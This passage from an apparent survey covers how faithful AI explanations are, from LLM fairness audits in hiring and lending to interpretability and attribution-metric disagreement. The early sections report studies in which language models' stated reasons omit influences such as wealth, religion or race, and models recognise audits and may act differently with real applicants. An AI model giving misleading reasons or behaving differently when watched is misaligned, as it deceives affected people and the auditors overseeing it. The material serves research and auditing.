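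Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers with different reasons. *Position* (2026) describes a model that had to guess which of two people was a top manager, given only that one liked birdwatching and the other didn't like travelling. In one run, the model picked the birdwatcher and wrote that birdwatching doesn't necessarily involve much travel. In another run of the same prompt, it picked the other person and made the opposite claim about birdwatching. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a test of faithfulness therefore can't rely on single runs.

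### Editing one detail of the prompt

Researchers change only one detail of the prompt, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. They run both versions many times and compare the model's answers and stated reasons. If the change affects the answers but the reasons never mention the detail, the explanations are unfaithful.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with some good qualities, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes but kept their ages and qualities the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The model's explanations often cited skills and age but never sex.

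In 2023, Turpin and colleagues designed questions to provoke explanations that hide social bias. They started from BBQ, a collection of questions that tests for social stereotypes, and added weak evidence about each person. A model could then use the evidence to justify a choice that really came from a stereotype. According to Matton and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues did find such explanations.

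Matton and colleagues turned the comparison into a score. A second language model lists the details in a question and writes versions in which one detail $c$ is missing or different. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The effect of the detail, CE, and the faithfulness of the explanations, $\mathcal F$, are

$$\mathrm{CE}(c)=\frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c'\in C'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathcal F(x)=\mathrm{corr}(\mathrm{CE},\mathrm{EE})$$

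Here $Y$ is the answer, $C'$ is the set of alternative values for the detail, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions of answers are. EE is the share of explanations that credit the detail. The correlation is high if the explanations most often credit the details with the largest effects.

In one question, a rich man was checking an oven and a low-income man was asking for help with measurements, and the task was to say who was generally incompetent.

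| Detail | Effect, GPT-3.5 | Credited, GPT-3.5 | Effect, GPT-4o | Credited, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o's explanations left out wealth, the only detail that had much effect on its answers. The model nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the ambiguity of the question as its reason. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The omission did not hide a stereotype; the researchers suspect that safety training makes the model avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity.

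A high score doesn't rule out hidden bias. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a large effect on its answers. Across 30 BBQ questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be different. Scores on 30 medical exam questions were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but none of its explanations mentioned it.

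### Are the reasons of newer models more faithful?

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian et al., 2026) applied a version of this score to 100 BBQ questions. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.78, Qwen3.5-27B 0.73 and Gemma 4 12B 0.62. The study used a different measure of distance between answers and reworded the questions, so these scores don't show whether models have improved, even though they look similar to the older models' scores.

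Explanations can fail by omitting a detail that influenced the answer or by crediting one that didn't. For Qwen3.5-27B, Luo and colleagues counted 12 details with much more influence than the explanations implied and 25 with much less. To deal with omissions, they delete every detail that the first explanation doesn't credit and have the model answer the shortened question. This halved the number of hidden influences for Qwen3.5-27B and raised Gemma's score to 0.82. It hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations credit different details from run to run. The method makes the answer fit the explanation, which may be what a bank wants, but it keeps any proxy that the explanation credits, such as postcode.

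In another test, a form of forward simulation, a second language model predicts the first model's answer to a related question, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects, minus any new mistakes it causes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports scores between 11.0% and 36.5%, so written explanations do contain information about how models behave. On BBQ, Luo and colleagues found scores of only 0.6% to 10.2% for their three models. The two papers tested different models, but the contrast suggests that good results on other questions may not carry over to questions about social bias.

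In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for hidden influences on language models' decisions. A language model reads a few applications and suggests details that might matter, and a program tests each detail on up to 2,500 applications. The program reports a hidden bias if the detail significantly shifts the decisions and the model's reasons mention it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasons mentioned religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem in one explanation and acceptable in the other.

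The 30% limit is hard to justify because many flips are unrelated to the detail. The effect and p-value for religion imply about 350 flipped decisions, roughly 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. If unrelated flips go both ways equally often, religion caused only about 90 of them. A model that cited religion in exactly those 90 cases would have a citation rate of 26%, which is below the limit, so the program would still report a hidden bias. Claude's rate was less than half that, so its reasons probably did leave out religion in some decisions it affected.

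Tests also differ in what they count as citing a detail. Arcuschin and colleagues count a detail as cited even if the explanation dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and in loan decisions Grok called demographics irrelevant. If race changes the decision anyway, that statement is false, but the program doesn't report the case. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, run a test where the user hints at an answer, and they count the hint as acknowledged only if the explanation relies on it. Among answers that switched to the hinted option, the acknowledgment rate was 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma.

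### How much changes without an edit?

An edit to a model's input is evidence of bias only if it changes the output more than rerunning the model on the unedited input does. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs seven times each. They then added a gender, ethnicity or region of origin to the CVs, or a name that suggested one, and checked which candidates dropped out of the top five for a job.

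| Model | Top-five places that change in a rerun | Top-five candidates who drop out after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |

Neither model showed a significant effect of the edits on scores or ranks. But an auditor who ran Luna only once before and once after an edit might see half of the shortlisted candidates drop out and wrongly conclude that the edit caused this.

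However, the two columns aren't quite comparable. After an edit, Ul Haq and colleagues rescored only one CV, while in a rerun every candidate's score could change. Reruns therefore change the shortlist more, and their figures may be too high a threshold for detecting bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of decisions about pain treatment, shows how much such a mismatch can matter. For the model gemma3, stating a different race or sex changed 5.7% of decisions about strong opioids when both versions used the same random seed, far below the 17.9% that changed in reruns. When the audit calculated both rates the same way, edits changed 19.3%, slightly more than reruns.

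Other features of a test can matter as much as the applicant's group. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first helped candidates as much as any demographic difference did. The models also nearly always recognised obvious audits, so they may behave differently with real applicants than in such tests.

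Some newer systems, called decision models, return a choice with a probability but no reasons, so an auditor can examine only the choices. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested such systems alongside ordinary language models on BBQ. Swapping two of the answer options changed between 0% and 72.6% of the choices, depending on the model. They recommend that audits always include both orders.

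### The Explanation Fairness Taxonomy

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) proposes the Explanation Fairness Taxonomy, which has five dimensions and eight metrics for measuring disparities in prose explanations.

| Dimension | Metric | Average difference within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Number of words | 29.9 |
| Verbosity | Number of distinct reasons | 3.7 |
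| Sentiment | Tone, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | 0.36 |
| Hedging | Weighted count of phrases such as "perhaps", divided by length | 0.0096 |
| Link to the decision | Change in the explanation when the model has to justify the opposite decision | 0.13 |
| Lexical complexity | School grade needed to read the text | 2.0 |
| Lexical complexity | Share of words that are different from each other | 0.045 |
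| Lexical complexity | Share of specialist terms | 0.011 |

Veldanda wrote 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. The prompts in a pair differ only in the person's demographic group, usually signalled by a name. Five models answered them, which gave up to 400 pairs of explanations. Each prompt includes the decision, and the model only has to justify it. The taxonomy therefore compares the explanations that people in different groups receive. It can't show whether a model reveals the real reasons for its decisions, because the model doesn't make the decisions in these prompts.

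For each metric $m$, the disparity between explanations $e_A$ and $e_B$ is

$$\Delta_m=|m(e_A)-m(e_B)|$$

Veldanda tests whether the typical disparity is above zero and finds that it is for all eight metrics, with p-values below $10^{-62}$. But these p-values provide no evidence about demographic groups. As with Balagopalan and colleagues' fidelity gaps, almost any result would pass the test, because an absolute difference can't be negative and even two runs of the same prompt can differ. If all 400 pairs differ, the test gives a p-value of about $1.4\times10^{-67}$, however small the differences are. Correcting for eight metrics can double this to $2.7\times10^{-67}$, the value reported for four of them.

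The size of a disparity is also hard to interpret without a control. Suppose both groups' explanations have the same average length and vary independently in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average absolute difference is then

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\approx1.13\,\sigma$$

A standard deviation of 11 words would be enough to produce the 12.6-word disparity reported for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Veldanda set the models to pick the most likely word at each step, which reduces random variation. But hosted models can still vary between runs, and changing any name may change the wording of the text. A proper control would be to run the same prompt twice and also to swap two names that suggest the same group. Only a disparity larger than the differences in both tests would suggest an effect of the demographic group.

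Qwen3 32B had the largest verbosity disparity, at 74.0 words, or 5.9 times LLaMA's. In some pairs, one person received an explanation of fewer than ten words while the other received several paragraphs. Veldanda limited responses to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and deleted Qwen's preliminary reasoning before counting words. If that reasoning used up most of the limit, the very short explanations may have been cut off.

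Signed differences are more informative because random variation tends to cancel out when they are averaged. Veldanda reports 25 signed differences, of which four are significant at the 5% level; chance alone would produce one or two. On average, explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men, and explanations for Muslims contained 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians. The result for religion is based on only eight pairs of prompts, each given to five models.

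Veldanda also tried telling the two models with the largest disparities to ignore personal characteristics or to treat everyone's explanation with equal care. These instructions reduced the disparity in the explanations' link to the decision by 78% to 95%, though Veldanda notes that making the explanations equally generic would have the same effect. They didn't significantly reduce the disparities in length, tone, hedging or complexity. Veldanda suggests that those disparities are hard to remove with a prompt because they come from training, but the instructions would also fail to remove them if they were random variation.

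### Finding and reducing bias inside a model

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on hiring decisions, using résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models showed little bias. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Arcuschin and colleagues later found smaller gaps, of 3 to 5 points, in the same directions on the same résumés.

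Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and again found no mention of either. Some of these changes may have been random, but the interview rates differed by 10 to 11 points, so the signal must have mattered in some of the cases.

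They reduced the bias by editing the models' activations. First, they ran a model on synthetic texts about two groups and averaged its activations for each. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction $u$ of length 1 that represents race or gender. During hiring decisions, they replaced each activation $v$ with

$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)u$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along that direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, the edit moves every activation to 2 and leaves the other directions alone. On four open models, this typically cut the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

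The edit also helped to identify a proxy for race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black college or a mainly White one. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Outputs alone can't show whether the models responded to race or to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. The edit reduced this gap too, even though its directions came from unrelated texts that stated a person's race or suggested it with a name. This is good evidence that the models were treating the college partly as a sign of race.

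Looking inside a model can also reveal associations that its answers don't show. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found demographic differences in more of the models' internal representations than in their answers. An association that never affects an answer harms nobody, but the hiring results suggest that a more realistic prompt might cause it to affect answers.

### Do internal features recognise the same meaning in different words?

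Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to look for race and gender. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and to reconstruct the activations from those features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents, such as watermelons or harmful requests.

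An auditor might find a feature for ethnicity and check whether it is active when the model assesses an applicant. If it isn't, the model may have ignored ethnicity, or the feature may have missed it. The relevant measure is the feature's sensitivity:

$$S_i=P\big(\text{feature } i \text{ is active on a reworded text}\mid \text{it is active on the original}\big)$$

High feature sensitivity is good, unlike high max-sensitivity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write ten new texts for each feature, resembling those that activate it. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of their new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. The failures weren't due to poor texts, since people judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the originals,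 compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Average sensitivity was lower in autoencoders with more features.

Tian and colleagues left out rarely active features, which may be the least reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied autoencoders that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each input. When both $k$ and the total number of features increased, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common ones fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. Varying the two separately showed that $k$ was responsible. Raising it from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the activations more accurately.

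Rare features often score just above the cut-off. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features score 5.00, 3.10 and 3.08. If a paraphrase lowers the second score to 3.07, that feature switches off and the third takes its place, although the activations have barely changed. Huang and colleagues trained the autoencoder to keep the original features ranked above others with similar scores, which raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points. Features can also be changed on purpose. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny, deliberate changes to the input could usually manipulate the features without much affecting the language model's own activations.

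Low sensitivity isn't always a fault. Huang and colleagues point out that some rare features may represent a particular word or sentence structure, and these should be inactive when a paraphrase removes it. An auditor looking for ethnicity needs a feature that responds to ethnicity however the text conveys it, and should test the feature on many phrasings before treating its inactivity as a sign that the model ignored ethnicity.

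## Do the tests agree with one another, and what do they measure?

A bank choosing an explanation method can run several methods on the same loan refusal, or score the methods with metrics such as deletion and infidelity. Either approach may give conflicting results, because the methods may rank the applicant's features differently and the metrics may rank the methods differently. A good metric could settle a disagreement between methods, but the bank would first need to know which metric to use.

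### Methods that rank features differently

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one checked whether the methods named the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, and thought it pointless to compare the sizes of attributions from different methods.

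Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|T_k(\phi_a)\cap T_k(\phi_b)|}{k}$$

Here $T_k(\phi)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest attributions in absolute value. Rank agreement counts shared features only if they have the same position, sign agreement counts them only if they have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs in the same order, compare the rankings of any features the user chooses.

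"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. On a network that classified news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On data about American defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in common, looked better there, but the data had only seven features and the comparison used the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71.

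Much of the disagreement was between two pairs of methods. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, the first pair gives feature $i$ its weight $w_i$, while the second gives it $w_ix_i$. The first pair therefore measures how steeply the output responds to the feature, and the second measures how much the feature contributed. Sarpong and Commey suggest that before reporting a conflict, an analyst should confirm that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare their baselines and their treatment of missing features, and then rule out sampling error.

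Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. Many gave reasons unrelated to the case, such as the method's theory or how recent its paper was. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules or offered no solution, but this figure comes from only 14 people who had encountered conflicting explanations at work. Seven of them had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

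### Metrics that rank methods differently

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested three fidelity metrics on a network that classified 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 86% accuracy. They used the metrics to score saliency maps from the absolute gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score back through the layers. As a control, they added an edge detector, which ignores the network.

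One metric deletes up to 100 pixels and records the average fall in the network's score. Another deletes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a small fall is good. The third alters single pixels and correlates their attributions with the resulting changes in the score.

When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did best if the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP did best if it was a random colour. When the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input coming last.

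Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranks the methods the same way on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give an alpha of 1 and random ones give about 0. If there are only two methods and one ranks higher on a share $p$ of a large number of images, then $\alpha=(2p-1)^2$. Researchers often call values below 0.65 unreliable, which with two methods means that the better one ranks higher on fewer than about 90% of images. Without the edge detector, the highest alpha for any metric was 0.37, equivalent to ranking higher on 80% of images. The single-pixel metric reached at most 0.09, equivalent to 65%.

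*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses this test, arguing that a metric must be reliable to be valid. Random error does make a metric less valid, but a low alpha can have other causes. If the replacement colour is fixed, the metric always gives the same map the same score, so the ranking of methods changes only because the images differ. One method may really be better on frogs and another on ships. The low values do show that an average over thousands of images is a poor guide to which method to trust on the next image.

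The metrics also agreed poorly about which images a method explained well. For SHAP, the correlation between the single-pixel metric and deletion from the top was 0.00. The correlation between the two deletion orders was 0.77, but this probably indicates disagreement, because a high score is good when deletion starts with the highest-ranked pixels and bad when it starts with the lowest-ranked. Unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed one of the scores, which they don't mention doing, SHAP tended to do well on one metric for the images on which it did badly on the other. One likely cause is that the network's confidence falls quickly on some images, whichever pixels are deleted.

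These results all come from a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) tries to make rankings more consistent by changing how the network is trained, which doesn't help a bank that has to explain the model it already uses.

### How the baseline changes the ranking

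Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, used deletion to compare over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the test with 11 baselines, including black pixels, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods varied widely between baselines.

A linear model shows why. Replacing feature $i$ with its baseline value $b_i$ lowers the output by

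$$w_i(x_i-b_i)$$

The output falls fastest if the tester removes the features in descending order of these drops, so the best possible ranking depends on $b$.

For example, suppose a bank's score is $f=x_1+3x_2$, and an applicant has spent $x_1=10$ years in her job and has a repayment rating of $x_2=1$. Her score is 13. The gradient is (1, 3), which ranks repayment first. Gradient times input is (10, 3), which ranks years in the job first. The table shows the deletion test results with a baseline of zero and with an average applicant as the baseline. A lower total is better.

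| Baseline | Ranking | Score after one deletion | Score after two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Gradient | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (0, 0) | Gradient times input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (9.5, 0.5) | Gradient | 11.5 | 11 | 22.5 |
| (9.5, 0.5) | Gradient times input | 12.5 | 11 | 23.5 |

The winning method changes, and both results are correct. Most of the applicant's score comes from her years in the job, but her repayment rating distinguishes her more from the average applicant. Integrated Gradients would win both times if it used the tester's baseline, because its attributions in a linear model exactly equal the drops in the formula. A comparison of methods can therefore depend on which method's baseline happens to match the test's.

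Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input is optimal for deletion in a linear model with a baseline of zero. They also claim that the plain gradient is optimal when the baseline adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. The second claim, as printed, has the wrong sign. The noise adds $w_i/2$ to the output on average, so altering the feature with the largest weight first raises the output fastest, which makes the gradient's ranking the worst possible. Their main point still holds, because the best order depends on the weights and not on the input.

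### Unrealistic inputs and an uninformative map

Stable rankings don't show that a metric measures faithfulness. Insertion's rankings changed little with the baseline, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's training data. Most of the deletion score came from more realistic images. Insertion starts from an image that is all baseline, so it favours methods that quickly restore something the network can recognise.

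The ideal baseline would remove information and keep the image realistic. Picard and colleagues measured how much each baseline lowered the network's output scores, and how far the altered images were from the nearest training image in the network's activations. The existing baselines that removed more information also produced less realistic images. Some weren't neutral either, since the network confidently assigned a class to an image made only of the baseline.

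Filling the gaps with a generative model keeps the image realistic but can restore the deleted information. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the tester deletes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow and the score hardly falls. Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that brings the activations just before the network's final layer as close to zero as possible, so that the image carries no evidence for any class. This gave a better compromise than the existing baselines. But every network needs its own baseline, the search may not find the best one, and a better compromise doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

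Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining in 2019. As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, the tester deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training image and trains a new network on the result. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy is better evidence of lost information. But the new network is a different model from the one being explained. Suppose income and savings carry the same information and the bank's model uses only income. After income is deleted, a retrained model would use savings instead and stay just as accurate, so a correct explanation would look wrong.

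A more basic failure is that an edge detector, whose maps contain no information about the network, got the best score in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment when the lowest-ranked pixels were painted over first. The detector ranks large areas of even colour lowest, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Testers should always include a control that does not depend on the model, and distrust any metric on which that control scores best.

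### Models with known answers

One way to get correct attributions to test against is to build models whose workings are known. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, each with a single kind of behaviour, and compared attributions with the expected ones. The table shows the average squared error.

| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight | A value of zero matters | Logical AND |
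|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

No method was best on every test. The tests also exposed a mistake in Captum, a popular software library, which applied one step of DeepLIFT to the wrong output. Correcting it cut the error on another test from 62.9 to zero. Such a benchmark may be most useful for finding bugs like this, because the right answer in that test was undisputed.

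In other tests, the answer key depends on a convention. Lee and colleagues derived their expected attributions by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. For the product model $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), removing one feature at a time would give a key of (1, 1), so (0.5, 0.5) would count as an error even though it is equally defensible. The scores also depend on settings. Kernel SHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, yet their errors on the AND test were 0.355 and 0.010.

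Results on a handmade network may not carry over to a trained one. When Lee and colleagues trained a network on data in which one feature cancels another, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.060, compared with 0.175 on the handmade network. They attribute the larger error to the handmade design, which pushes the gradients to zero.

### Toolkits, cards and checklists

Toolkits make metrics easy to run. Lee and colleagues describe Quantus as a collection of over 30 metrics that developers apply to their own data and models. OpenXAI adds real data sets, trained models and a generator of synthetic data, but the correct explanations supplied with the synthetic data are guaranteed only for the most accurate possible model. With either toolkit, developers still have to decide which metric suits their purpose, and a developer who can compute 30 metrics can publish only the few that favour her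 method.

MetaQuantus, which Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests the metrics themselves by checking whether their scores stay much the same under slight noise and change under heavy disruption. A metric could pass both checks and still measure the wrong property.

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) want authors to publish a standard card with every new metric, as they propose in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*. The card states which property the metric is meant to measure, what it assumes, how it could be gamed, when it fails, and which metric should take priority when metrics conflict. In their sample card for deletion, they warn that a method could score well by picking pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. They prefer deletion to insertion when the user needs to know which features are necessary for the prediction.

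The sample also shows that a card can easily mislead readers. It describes cheating as a way to get a "high" score and says that correlated features can make the score "artificially low" for a good explanation. Both statements are backwards, because a low deletion score is good. The template has no field for which direction is good, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the attributions themselves. It lists what researchers should report: what an absent feature means, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of perturbations, and any rule for dividing the score between layers. Readers can then tell whether two studies addressed the same question, although researchers who complete the whole checklist could still recommend opposite methods.

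### Is agreement between methods evidence of truth?

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that when there is no known correct explanation to check against, trust should depend on whether different methods agree. If several methods with different weaknesses give the same explanation, it is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. They add conditions because methods can agree and all be wrong. The methods must have the same goal and give different explanations for clearly different predictions. Each method must also, on its own, give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases.

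Agreement between two methods is strong evidence that they are right if their errors are independent. Suppose a model has ten features, and each method identifies the most important one correctly 70% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine. Both are right in 49% of cases and agree on the same wrong feature in only 1%, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. If the second method always gives the same answer as the first, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree.

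Real methods are often closer to copies of one another than to independent methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit linear models to altered inputs, and Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between them on photographs. In *XAI-Units*, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had the same error of 0.175 when one feature cancelled another, because all three gave both features zero, which was wrong according to the answer key.

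Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes this consensus a training objective, with a setting for how much disagreement to allow. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but an auditor can't infer this from the agreement, since the developer trained for it.

Disagreement also doesn't show that a method is wrong, as the attributions (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) for the product model illustrate. Under Schuster and Boge's requirement that methods share a goal, some of these conflicts wouldn't count against the methods, but only if "goal" is defined narrowly enough to include the baseline and the treatment of joint effects. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how well their criteria predict correct explanations. Until someone does, agreement seems to be only modest evidence of correctness, though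 stronger when the methods work in different ways.

### What should a faithful explanation get right?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the metrics conflict because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A list of two features could mean either that the model needs them for the prediction or that they are enough for it. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in a common form with three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. For the infidelity metric, the choices are random perturbations, a small squared error and the average.

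They then ask which choices suit the notice that an American lender must send after refusing a loan. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference profile's score among the features, and listing the largest contributors as reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who only just qualifies, because the notice should tell the applicant where she fell short. Official guidance gives a similar comparison as an example. The Wells Fargo illustration used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

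Joint effects are harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A past missed payment adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each joint factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure is a mistake in the applicant's file, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

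Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite problem. If either of two factors is enough to trigger the penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Shanklin and colleagues find that neither the regulations nor the purposes of the notice fully settle the choice.

Shanklin and colleagues summarise *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe and colleagues, 2026) as a call to specify formally what an explanation should achieve. There is a strong case for doing this first, because without a stated goal nobody can say whether a metric is valid or what the answer key for a synthetic model should contain. But the loan example has two precise goals, dividing responsibility for the refusal and finding the most useful correction, and they lead to different notices. Formal definitions make that conflict visible, but a regulator or lender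 still has to choose between the goals. They should choose before anyone sees the scores, so that a lender can't pick whichever metric makes its explanations look best.

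## Which gaps do reviews find between the families of methods?

Researchers have studied some families of interpretability methods far more than others, so a bank may know what its explanations should achieve and still find no suitable test. Reviews that sort and count the methods show where the gaps are. In December 2020, Linardatos and colleagues sorted methods by four purposes: explaining an existing black-box model, building a white-box model, making a model fairer, and analysing how sensitive its predictions are. They split the first and last purposes in two and listed 124 methods across six tables.

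| Purpose | Methods | Type of data |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining neural networks | 16 | 13 for images only, 1 for text only, 2 for several types |
| Explaining any black box | 16 | All for tables, 9 of them also for images or text |
| Building white-box models | 5 | All for tables |
| Promoting fairness | 28 | 27 for tables, 1 for text |
| Traditional sensitivity analysis | 14 | All for tables |
| Adversarial examples | 45 | 25 for images, 17 for text, 3 for graphs |

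A table here is a set of records, such as a bank's, with one row per person and one column per feature. A graph is a network of connected items, such as the users of a social network.

### Do fairness and sensitivity methods explain anything?

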